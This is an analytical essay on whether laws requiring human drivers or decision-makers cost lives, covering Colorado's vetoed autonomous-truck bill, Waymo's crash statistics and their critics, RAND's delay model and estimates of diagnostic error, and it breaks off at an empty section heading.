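# The argument that insisting on human decision-makers costs lives and welfare

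## The argument and the rule it is directed against

A human-decision requirement is a law, rule or moral norm under which a human must make or approve a given kind of decision, regardless of what a machine could do. Some are statutes, such as those that mandate a licensed driver in a self-driving vehicle. Others are professional habits, or a conviction that certain choices belong to people. The main moral argument against these requirements starts from the fact that people make mistakes and take time. Drivers crash, doctors miss diseases, and officials refuse or delay claims that they ought to pay. If a machine would do less harm in the same job, a rule that keeps the human there causes people to die or lose money.

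### The Colorado truck bill

In May 2026 the Colorado legislature passed House Bill 26-1286, on self-driving commercial trucks. The final text, Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning a Requirement That a Commercial Motor Vehicle Have a Human Present* (2026), required a person with a commercial driver's license to be in the cab whenever a truck rated at 26,001 pounds or more drove itself. That person had to monitor the truck and intervene to avoid illegal or unsafe driving, and had to sit in the driver's seat if the load was hazardous. The penalty was $1,000 for a first offense and doubled with each further offense. The House passed the bill 59 to 4 and the Senate 27 to 8, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026).

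Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on May 28, citing safety as one reason. According to The Colorado Sun (2026), he said it would have the opposite of its intended effect because it would keep out technology that could make the roads safer. He also called human error the leading cause of crashes, according to Kiowa County Press' *Governor Polis vetoes 4 bills passed by Colorado Legislature* (2026).

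The industry had made the same case to a Senate committee two weeks earlier. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026), which represents technology, ridesharing, trucking and automotive companies, wrote that the bill would "effectively prohibit autonomous trucking operations in Colorado" and shut out "life-saving transportation technologies". It cited about 40,000 traffic deaths a year in the United States and blamed human error for the overwhelming majority. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB26-1286* (2026) shows that the state's transportation department and State Patrol also testified against the bill, while the Teamsters union, the Colorado AFL-CIO and Climate Jobs Colorado testified for it.

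Reason's opinion column *The Slow Approval of Self-Driving Cars Is Costing Lives* gives a blunter version of the reply. It compares driver mandates with slow drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration. Patients who die waiting for a drug do not know why they could not get it, and the columnist expected deaths on the road caused by slow approval to go unnoticed in the same way.

### The four premises

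Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human deciders cause a certain amount of death or loss.
2. An available machine would cause less in the same conditions.
3. The requirement is what blocks the gain, and no lesser human role would recover it.
4. Nothing that the requirement protects is worth the difference.

Therefore, those who keep the requirement in force should relax it.

Hardly anyone disputes that human decision-makers cause harm, but the size of that harm is weaker evidence than it seems. The figure of 40,000 deaths is for American roads, where people do nearly all of the driving, and is only an upper limit on the lives that better drivers of any kind could save. It also covers all vehicles and drivers, whereas the Colorado bill concerned heavy trucks.

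The claim about the machine has two conditions. The machine has to be available for use now or soon, and it has to be compared with humans working in the same circumstances, because a professional trucker on a dry interstate and a tired commuter on a city street crash at different rates. Land Line's *States move to slam brakes on self-driving trucks* reports that supporters of a similar bill in Alaska made this second point when they said that nobody had proved self-driving trucks safe on snow and ice. The industry association's letter reports more than 145 million autonomous miles and a "tremendous safety record", but it gives no crash rate for automated trucks or for human truckers on the same roads.

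The claim that the requirement blocks the gain is weakest in the Colorado case. The bill would have let a computer drive every mile it could otherwise have driven, provided that a licensed person rode along. When the association called this an effective ban, it was predicting that companies would not pay for both an automated driver and a human one. That is plausible, since much of the commercial appeal of a driverless truck lies in not having a driver who must be paid and must rest. But there is some evidence that companies do at times run automated trucks with a person aboard for reasons of their own. Land Line's *Self-driving trucks roll back into statehouse fights* recalls that Aurora Innovation, a developer of self-driving trucks, decided to put people back in the driver's seat of trucks it had presented as driverless.

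The words "no lesser human role" account for a possible compromise. If a person who supervised trucks remotely, or rode only with the riskiest loads, would preserve most of the gain, the argument would support that smaller role and give no reason to remove people altogether. Polis's office had proposed a similar compromise, limiting the rule to cases such as oversized vehicles, school buses and hazardous materials, but the proposal failed, according to the Miami Herald's *Gov. Jared Polis' first vetoes of year include social media warrants bill* (2026).

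The last premise is a value judgment, which crash statistics cannot establish. Defenders of driver mandates often say that the mandates protect jobs, among other things. Pete Harckham, the sponsor of a New York bill, said that automation threatened the livelihood of nearly 80,000 truck and bus drivers in his state, as Land Line reported. The industry association responded to this concern by citing an estimated shortage of 78,000 truck drivers and a government-funded study that predicted a net rise in employment. If that is right, the requirement protects fewer jobs than its supporters think, and there is less to weigh against the lives saved. But the premise also assumes that whatever the requirement protects can be compared with deaths avoided and found to matter less, and some people reject that comparison outright.

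### The cost as a formula

The claims about human harm, machine harm and the blocked gain together define a quantity, the cost of the requirement. This is the number of deaths, or the amount of loss, that occurs with the requirement in force and would not have occurred without it:

L = N × s × (h − m)

Here N is the number of decisions of the relevant kind over some period, and s is the share of them that the requirement keeps from machines. For driving, miles driven can stand in for the number of decisions. The human benchmark, h, is the estimated rate of harm per decision if humans had decided in the same conditions as the machine, and m is the machine's own rate.

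To derive the formula, suppose that machines would make a share a of the decisions with the requirement in force and a larger share b without it. Total harm is then N × [(1 − a)h + am] with the requirement and N × [(1 − b)h + bm] without it. The difference is N × (b − a) × (h − m), so s is b − a. Thus s excludes decisions that machines would make even with the requirement, and decisions that people would make even without it because the machine was too expensive or nobody had built it.

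In an invented example, a state has 2 billion heavy-truck miles a year, and a requirement keeps a tenth of them from machines (s = 0.1). The death rate per billion miles is 15 for human drivers and 9 for automated ones, so the requirement causes 2 × 0.1 × (15 − 9), or 1.2, deaths a year. If companies would still automate half of the blocked miles by putting an attendant in the cab, and the attendant made no difference to safety, s falls to 0.05 and the deaths to 0.6. If s is 0.1 but the machine's true rate is 17, the result is −0.4, meaning the requirement prevents 0.4 deaths a year.

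Each term can be zero, with different consequences:

- **N** is zero when the decisions never arise, as with a rule on automated school buses in a place that has no school buses. More often lawmakers shrink N by narrowing a rule. The Colorado bill left out lighter trucks, and it would have expired on September 1, 2031.
- **s** is zero when the requirement changes nothing. In his letter vetoing an earlier Colorado bill in 2025, Polis himself wrote that the country had "yet to see widespread adoption of autonomous commercial vehicles", a line that CDLLife's *Colorado Governor vetoes bill to require a CDL holder* quotes. Where no company is ready to run driverless trucks, a law against them costs no lives that year.
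- **h** is zero when people do no harm in decisions of that kind, and then a machine has nothing to improve on.
- **m** is zero when the machine never does harm. This makes the cost as large as it can be, N × s × h. The cost disappears when m equals h.

The share s can also grow over time. In his 2026 letter, Polis wrote of innovation that "would improve safety in the future", so his objection concerned deaths in later years more than deaths in 2026. A full estimate would add up L year by year. It would require guessing how fast companies would have adopted the machines and whether a few years of lost experience in one state would slow the technology elsewhere. Both guesses would be much less certain than a count of crashes.

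Treating N as fixed is a further simplification. Brian Norman of the Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted in Washington Examiner's *Embracing the future* (2026) that autonomous trucks would make freight cheaper. Cheaper freight may mean more miles driven. In the invented state, an extra 0.1 billion automated miles would add 0.9 deaths at the machine's rate, cancelling three quarters of the reduction in deaths. People would also have the goods those trucks carried.

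The same formula works for harms other than death if h and m are measured in the same unit. For a benefits office, h might be the money that claimants lose per decision through errors and delay when humans decide, and m the loss under an automated system.

### Delegating a task and giving up authority

Delegating a task means letting a machine make a class of decisions under rules that humans set and can change. Human authority, by contrast, means that humans are entitled to set those rules and revoke the delegation, and are accountable for the result.

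Colorado law already lets a person use an automated driving system if the system can comply with every state and federal law that applies to what it is doing. Legislators wrote that condition and can tighten or withdraw it. In 2026 they voted to tighten it, and the elected governor stopped them. People made both decisions, and nobody in the dispute proposed that a computer should decide whether trucks need drivers.

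A person can also be held responsible for a crash without sitting in the cab. According to Iowa Public Radio's *Self-driving cars would need a human in the vehicle* (2026), an Iowa House bill would have required a licensed driver in self-driving commercial vehicles, and legislators also advanced a separate bill making the owner of a self-driving vehicle liable for injuries, damage and traffic violations.

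The four premises support delegating tasks. They compare rates of harm across a class of decisions, and a low crash rate doesn't justify letting a machine write the traffic code or making a delegation permanent. A critic can fairly object that delegating a task is hard to separate from giving up authority over it, because that authority may weaken once few people can still perform the task or judge how well the machine does. This objection concerns the effects of delegation over time and needs separate evidence.

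### Rules defended by results and rules held inviolable

People can support the same requirement for different reasons, and the argument affects those reasons differently. Iowa Public Radio reported that Tamara Marcus, a lobbyist for a Teamsters local, backed the Iowa driver rule on the ground that "the technology just isn't there yet". This defends the rule by its results. It amounts to a claim that m is too high, which good enough data would refute. The Colorado bill also tied the rule to its results, directing the chief of the State Patrol to study its effects on safety and report by November 2030 on whether to keep it.

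Norman disputes that driver mandates work this way in practice. He wants safety rules "tied to performance, not headcount", and he complains that a driver mandate makes a truck's actual safety irrelevant. He has a point about the Colorado text, under which no truck, however safe, could have earned an exemption before the rule expired. He also believes that the real purpose is to protect jobs. Some proposals do seem intended to do more than prevent crashes. *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars* (Timar-Wilcox, 2026) describes an ordinance under consideration in September 2026 that would require a driver in driverless cars and require that the driver be paid the minimum wage. The wage requirement has no obvious bearing on safety. But jobs are also an outcome that governments routinely weigh against others, and a legislator who wants to protect them can still consider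 how many deaths that would justify.

Other people treat a requirement as inviolable. Someone who believes that no machine may send anyone to prison, however fair its sentences, will not be swayed by a lower error rate. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca named this kind of commitment in *Protected Values* (1997). A protected value is one that its holder says may not be traded for any benefit, however large. In their account, such values express absolute rules about actions rather than their consequences. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's related term "sacred value" refers to a value that members of a community treat as beyond comparison with ordinary goods, reacting with outrage to anyone who proposes a trade.

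A requirement counts as a protected or sacred value only if people hold it inviolable. Its defender can then accept every number in the formula and still reject the premise that nothing the requirement protects is worth the difference. Most public defenses of the truck bills do not treat the requirement as inviolable. The closest to an exception is a remark by Ted Eischeid, an Alaska legislator, that a real driver inside a massive truck gives people peace of mind, but even peace of mind is a benefit that one could weigh. What people say in a hearing may differ from what they feel, since someone who finds a driverless truck wrong in itself has good reason to talk to a committee about snow and ice.

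### The broader claim that slowing AI costs lives

This argument is often accompanied by a larger claim, whose best-known wording comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) declared that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented had it not been slowed are "a form of murder". His examples of causes of death that AI could fix included car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. His firm still promotes the essay, and on January 1, 2026, it reposted the episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss it.

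Andreessen's claim is about the pace at which companies develop AI in general. The four-premise argument concerns one rule about one kind of decision, and it requires a machine that is available to make that decision. For an AI that nobody has built, both m and the date at which s would rise above zero are unknown. Andreessen's claim also covers "any" slowdown, including one that gave engineers time to fix a dangerous system, whereas the truck argument could succeed for highways in Colorado and fail for highways in Alaska. Fortune (2023) replied at the time by asking about the lives that AI might end. Those lives belong in m, but for AI as a whole nobody has the equivalent of a crash record from which to estimate it.

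His charge of murder also goes further than the case against a driver mandate needs to. The case requires only that deaths under the rule count for something, not that a legislator who votes for the rule is a killer.

On human authority, though, Andreessen says much the same as more cautious advocates of delegation. He grants that machines make decisions for us and that this removes some choice from our lives, but he thinks material abundance more than makes up for the loss. He also insists that people will always be "the masters of technology". Someone can support delegating decisions to AI without supporting faster AI development, or the reverse. A person can want driverless trucks on the road this year and a slower race to build more powerful systems, and a truckers' union could welcome faster AI research in medicine while fighting for a human driver in every cab.

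## Road deaths and laws that require a human driver

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025 and remain the leading cause of death for people aged 5 to 29, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) that crashes killed 36,640 people in the United States that year, 6.7% fewer than in 2024. That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles driven. U.S. deaths kept falling in the first half of 2026, to 16,750, or 1.02 per 100 million miles, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). The figure of 40,000 deaths a year that the industry association cited in Colorado is now too high.

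Automated cars could prevent only some of these deaths. WHO notes that more than half of the people who die on the world's roads are walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle. An automated car may avoid a pedestrian whom a human driver would have hit, but it cannot prevent a motorcyclist's death on a road that no automated car uses.

### What the 94% figure measures

Advocates of automation often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) summarizes the federal survey that produced this number. Between 2005 and 2007, investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. They normally gave each crash a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that caused the crash. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of cases, to a vehicle in 2%, and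 to the environment in 2%.

NHTSA warned in the same document that the critical reason is often just the last failure in a chain, and that readers should not take it as the cause of the crash or a finding of fault. If a driver takes a badly lit bend too fast in the rain and hits a tree, the investigator records a driver's error, though better lighting or a lower speed limit might also have prevented the crash. Streetsblog USA (2020) complained that organizations kept citing the figure as the share of crashes caused by human error, despite the warning.

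Even where a driver's mistake was decisive, a machine might make the same one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reviewed more than 5,000 case files from the survey to see which crashes automation would avoid. Its *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) counts two groups as avoidable: crashes that came only from failures of perception (23% of the total) and crashes in which the driver was drunk, asleep or otherwise incapacitated (10%). The other two thirds might still happen unless designers made the cars more cautious than people are. Speeding, illegal maneuvers and similar decisions contributed to about 40% of the crashes, and a car that drove as fast as its passengers wished could repeat them.

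The institute's one-third figure is not a forecast either, because the institute assumed that sensors never fail and left out mistakes that only machines make. It also assumed that the cars would take the same risks as people, although a company can program its cars to keep to the speed limit. Counting crashes is the only way to learn how often these cars cause harm.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

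The most detailed count comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo includes only "rider-only" miles, which its cars drove with no human driver inside. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million such miles: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

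Federal rules require operators of automated vehicles to report crashes, including minor ones. Waymo uses these reports to count the crashes its cars were in, regardless of fault, in three overlapping categories: those that injured anyone, those that set off an airbag, and those that seriously injured or killed someone. Injuries to pedestrians and people in other cars are included. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police data on human drivers also omit such vehicles.

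The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo then makes three further choices, each of which affects the result:

- It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Since Waymo's own figure counts every crash that one of its cars was in, the second rate is the fair comparison.
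- It gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of a city where its cars drive most. Dense districts usually have more crashes per mile.
- It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32% of them to the police. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

The correction for unreported crashes is the easiest to question, since reporting may differ from city to city, but it explains little of the gap. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

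Waymo developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. The main one, by Kusano, Scanlon, Chen, McMurry, Gode and Victor, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo says the study found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Trent Victor, the last author, is Waymo's director of safety research. Peer review let outside experts look for mistakes in the method, but Waymo was still studying its own product.

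### Working through the crash counts

For the period through June 2026, Waymo reports the rates and percentages below. The expected and actual counts follow from them by arithmetic.

| Crash category | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate per million miles | Expected with human drivers | Actual | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% (841 fewer) |
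| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | about 437 | about 80 | 82% (357 fewer) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | about 58 | about 3 | 95% (55 fewer) |

The figures in the last row come from dividing the 55 avoided crashes by 0.948, the reduction before rounding. That gives 58 expected crashes, and subtracting the 55 avoided leaves 3 that happened.

Three crashes is a small count, and chance could easily have made it one or six. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that would fit the observed count reasonably well. For three crashes, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 crashes would be 85% fewer than 58. Luck therefore affects the exact estimate of a 95% reduction, but it does not explain why the reduction is so large. A few recent cases may also be missing, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only once it has the police report.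 Two more crashes would lower the reduction to 91%.

At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. A driverless fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death. So even a record of no deaths would have been only modest evidence that the cars save lives.

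David Zipper (2026), a transportation writer at MIT, reports in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by the time they had driven about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out to him that this is a higher death rate per mile than the average American driver's. The difference tells us little, because 1.4 deaths would be expected over that distance at the 2025 national rate, and chance alone would produce two or more about 40% of the time. The comparison is also unfair to Waymo, because the national rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas Waymo's count includes every fatal crash that involved one of its cars, even as a bystander. The national rate also covers rural roads and freeways, so it is only a rough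 guide to scale and can't replace a local benchmark.

Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles. Waymo has said it drives over 4 million miles a week. If its fleet stopped growing, its total would reach 2 billion in a little over eight years.

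Until then, anyone making a claim about lives saved has to infer deaths from injuries. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. It reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Both approaches are reasonable but could mislead. Henry Liu, who directs a vehicle research center at the University of Michigan, suggested to Zipper that robotaxi passengers may wear seat belts less often, which would make a given crash deadlier. Waymo requires its passengers to wear them, but some may not comply.

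### Objections to the comparison

Liu's main complaint is that Waymo controls the information. "We don't have the raw data," he said, and he wants controlled experiments that account for weather and road conditions. Waymo answers that anyone can download its crash list, mileage and benchmarks and repeat the calculation. This partly answers the complaint, because outsiders can check the arithmetic and the choice of benchmark, and Waymo would risk federal action if it hid a reportable crash. But outsiders still depend on Waymo for the mileage and can't examine the sensor recordings of near misses.

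A second criticism is that the data come only from urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, a limit that analysts have pointed out, according to Quartz (2026). Liu noted that most of these roads have speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo's cars do use freeways, but the company leaves those miles out because it has too few for a comparison. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the omission barely affects the comparison on city streets, but it makes the result much harder to apply elsewhere. None of Waymo's five cities gets much snow, so the data don't show whether automated trucks can cope with ice, which some Alaskans doubted.

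Waymo's choice of which human drivers to compare its cars with is harder to defend. It uses everyone on the road, including drunk drivers, and Potter (2026), in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports that 11,904 of the 39,254 American road deaths in 2024 involved an alcohol-impaired driver. The effect of requiring a human driver depends on who would drive in the robotaxi's place. If a robotaxi replaces a human taxi, the right benchmark is a taxi driver, who is probably sober and may well be better than average. Waymo says there are no public data for calculating a crash rate for taxi or ride-hailing drivers. Some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves home from a bar, so Waymo's comparison could either overstate or understate the safety benefit.

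Waymo's cars are also newer than most. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe what they call a risk subsidy. An automated car could have 10% fewer deaths than the average vehicle entirely because it has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, even if the computer driver were worse than a person driving the same car. There is some evidence against this explanation in Waymo's case. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than for those from model years 2018 to 2021.

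Koopman told Zipper about another problem. About half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with no passenger, so there are fewer people aboard to be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This is a good reply for injuries in general, but it is less complete for serious injuries, where the total is only three crashes.

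Other critics doubt that the technology alone explains Waymo's safety record. Waymo's cars can request help from remote workers in confusing situations, and Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that safety claims should describe this "human babysitting". An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found that the remote assistance followed industry practice, but little is publicly known about how many workers there are per car. Waymo has therefore tested cars with nobody at the wheel but a person on call, which is one of the lesser human roles that a legislature could require instead of a driver.

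Waymo's low crash rate is also evidence about only one company. A spokesman for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told Zipper that there was too little data on Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxis to draw any conclusion. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about the event, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024. Unless a law allowing driverless cars also sets a performance standard, it allows unsafe ones as well as safe ones, so one company's low crash rate is a stronger argument for letting that company operate than for letting every company operate.

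### Software failures and the people they put at risk

In December 2025 Waymo issued a voluntary recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Cummings suspected a faulty software update, and Waymo did not directly address this. Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, but independently, whereas a fault in shared software affects every car that runs it. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since miles driven by an older version may be weak evidence of the new one's safety. Waymo replies that it tests each major update on the road and in simulation before release. If Waymo restarted its count after every major update, it could never accumulate enough miles to show anything about deaths. Reporting recent miles alongside the total might be more practical.

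Koopman and Widen warned in 2024 that a large power cut could make many automated cars fail at once. On December 20, 2025, a blackout in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major intersections. Zipper mentions no injuries from the blackout, but it still undermines the confidence intervals in one respect, because they are calculated as if crashes were independent of each other. If a rare failure could cause fifty crashes in an afternoon, the crash record would not reflect that risk until the failure happened.

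Koopman and Widen's broader objection is that a fall in total deaths can hide a rise among particular people. In one of their invented cases, automated cars halve road deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who imagines automated cars that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, and doubts that the public would accept this even though it would save 900 lives on balance. Koopman and Widen name road workers, people with disabilities and people with darker skin among the groups that a machine might serve badly.

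Waymo's figures through June 2026 show no such shift between the main groups of road users. Crashes that injured pedestrians were down 93%, those that injured cyclists 86%, and those that injured motorcyclists 82%. Figures for narrower groups are not available. If a car had trouble with closed lanes at construction sites, for instance, it would endanger a small number of road workers, and the harm could be too small to notice in the total for pedestrians.

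If a company or regulator finds such a pattern, the company can correct the software, and a regulator can keep the cars away from schools or roadworks until it does. Neither remedy requires a human driver. So the possibility of shifted risk is a good reason to demand detailed reporting and fast recalls, but a weaker reason to put a person in every car all day. That possibility still affects the last of the four premises, because someone who thinks the distribution of deaths matters will not accept that a lower total settles the issue.

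### More driving and cheaper remedies

Automated cars could be safer per mile and still increase the number of crashes if they lead to more driving. Zipper calculates that if they were 20% safer per mile than human drivers but increased total driving by 30%, crashes would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). He expects more driving because people will take longer trips when they can work or rest on the way, and because robotaxis travel empty between passengers.

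The effect is much less worrying at Waymo's current crash rate. Its cars have 18% of the human rate of injury crashes, so injuries fall as long as more than 18 of every 100 robotaxi miles replace miles that people would have driven. The rest could be new trips or miles driven without passengers. Trips that replace train travel do add injuries, because trains are very safe. Zipper's warning would apply fully to a company whose cars were only slightly safer than human drivers.

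He also argues that governments have better ways to prevent deaths, including devices that stop drivers from exceeding the speed limit, limits on the size of SUVs and pickups, protected bike lanes, roundabouts, speed cameras and more public transit. Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a full year without a pedestrian or cyclist death, and neither has robotaxis. Potter reports that NHTSA has postponed by two years the US deadline for automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles, a measure that does not involve driverless cars. NHTSA expected the standard to prevent 362 deaths and 24,000 injuries once fully in force.

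This is a strong argument about priorities, particularly against anyone who presents automation as a reason to do nothing else. It works less well as a defense of driver mandates, because a city can both build bike lanes and admit robotaxis, and private investors pay for most of the robotaxis. Safer streets would lower human drivers' crash rate, which is h in the formula for the requirement's harm, and so reduce the number of crashes that the requirement leaves unprevented.

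### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

The best-known attempt to calculate how many lives would be lost by delaying automated cars is *The Enemy of Good* (2017) by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They compared a policy that let the cars onto the market once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. The comparison covered 500 possible futures, which differed in such things as how fast people bought the cars and how fast the cars improved. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

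The argument is that self-driving cars save nobody while a country waits for safer ones. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save few people per mile, but they would start saving them earlier, and experience on the road would help their makers develop better cars sooner. Waymo cites the study when people ask why it does not wait until its technology is perfect.

Nine years later, some of the assumptions look doubtful. Waymo, the leading company, never quite faced a choice between releasing mediocre cars early and waiting for excellent ones. Its reduction in injury crashes already exceeds RAND's 75% threshold where it operates. Adoption has been slow, however. Waymo drives 4 million miles a week, roughly 0.006% of the 3.3 trillion or so miles Americans drive each year. RAND's large totals depend on automated cars doing a sizable share of all driving, and no state's requirement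 for a human driver is the main reason they don't yet do so.

The model also depends on a regulator being able to tell when a car is 10% safer. A rough calculation suggests that detecting this difference from deaths would take more than 30 billion miles of driving. RAND researchers had themselves raised the problem a year earlier, in a 2016 paper whose abstract Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. The paper concluded that proving safety by test driving could take hundreds of millions or even hundreds of billions of miles, and recommended regulations that could change as evidence came in. Koopman and Widen add that hurried deployment can itself cause deaths, and cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Hurried deployment can also slow the technology down, as General Motors found with Cruise.

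A driver mandate also differs somewhat from the delay that RAND modeled, because companies would have kept gathering experience from the trucks they still chose to run under a rule like Colorado's.

### Where the driver requirements stand

This evidence is an imperfect match for the legal disputes. Waymo's record concerns passenger cars on city streets, while the Colorado bill and many like it concern heavy trucks, which do much of their driving on highways.

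California has had the longest fight over automated trucks. Its legislature twice passed bills to require a trained human safety operator in automated vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, in 2023 and 2024. The Teamsters supported the bills as a protection for other road users and for truckers' jobs. In Congress, the AMERICA DRIVES Act, which a California Republican introduced in July 2025, would instead let automated trucks cross state lines with nobody aboard. Zipper worries that inflated safety claims will help the industry persuade Congress to take such decisions away from states and cities. For trucks, at least, Waymo's data don't justify that, because they exclude freeways and include no vehicle with the weight or stopping distance of a loaded tractor-trailer.

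Waymo's data are more relevant to disputes over robotaxis. When Waymo received permission to test in New York City in August 2025, New York State required a person behind the wheel. Pete Harckham has sponsored his bill there in defense of driving jobs. Boston city councilors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that, like the Minneapolis proposal, would require a human operator in automated vehicles. Unions and ride-hailing drivers were opposing robotaxis at the time.

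Suppose a rule of this kind keeps 50 million robotaxi miles a year out of a city, and people drive those miles instead. With Waymo's rates for Phoenix, where human drivers have about 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.01, the rule would lead to roughly 50 × (0.10 − 0.01), or 4.5, more serious-injury crashes a year. With the rates for San Francisco, 0.39 and 0.02, it would lead to about 18.5 more. The effect on deaths is less certain and much smaller. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.55 deaths over that distance, so the rule could add no more than that, even if robotaxis never killed anyone.

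A council that wants to protect drivers' jobs can weigh the number of jobs against those injuries. The rule is harder to defend on safety grounds than it was five years ago, though a council in Minneapolis or Boston could reasonably ask for a winter of data before dropping it.

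## Diagnostic errors by doctors and by machines

Misdiagnosis probably kills or disables many more Americans each year than road crashes do, but nobody counts its victims directly. Police record fatal crashes, but if a doctor mistakes a stroke for ordinary dizziness, the hospital may later record only the stroke. Even a careful reviewer may not know whether an earlier diagnosis would have helped. The case for letting machines diagnose therefore depends on estimates that involve more steps and more guesswork than counting Waymo's crashes.

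*Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors* quotes a well-established definition from the National Academy of Medicine, which advises the US government. The Academy defines a diagnostic error as a failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of a patient's health problem, or to communicate that explanation to the patient. Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021) used a narrower definition in *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a review of records from 21 English general practices. They counted only missed opportunities to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence available, so a doctor who had no sign of the disease made no error.

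### Where the figure of 795,000 comes from

The best-known American estimate comes from *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023). It estimates that missed or late diagnoses of dangerous diseases kill about 371,000 people a year and permanently disable 424,000, a total of 795,000. The deaths alone are roughly ten times the number on American roads.

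The calculation starts with individual diseases:

serious harms = new cases per year × share missed or diagnosed late × share of those errors that end in death or permanent disability

Hospital records from 2012 to 2014 showed about 952,000 stroke cases a year. Clinical studies suggested that doctors initially missed 17.5% of them, or about 166,000. A little over half of those errors led to serious harm, affecting about 94,000 people.

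The team repeated this for 15 diseases: five kinds of vascular event, five infections and five cancers. These accounted for 403,000 serious harms. The team then applied average error rates to other diseases in the same three groups, which brought the total to 603,000. Earlier clinical research had attributed 75.8% of serious harm from misdiagnosis to these three groups, so the team divided 603,000 by 0.758 to reach 795,000. Almost half of the total therefore comes from diseases for which the team had no specific error rate.

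Doctors' accuracy varies widely by disease. They missed 1.5% of heart attacks but 62% of spinal abscesses. Heart attacks were more common than strokes, but missed heart attacks led to only about 10,000 serious harms, so a machine that never missed one could prevent only about that many.

Newman-Toker and colleagues give a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. When they counted only each hospital patient's main diagnosis, the estimate fell to 549,000. They also point out that Americans see a doctor more than a billion times a year, so the chance that any one visit leads to serious harm from misdiagnosis is below 0.1%.

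### Disputes over the estimate

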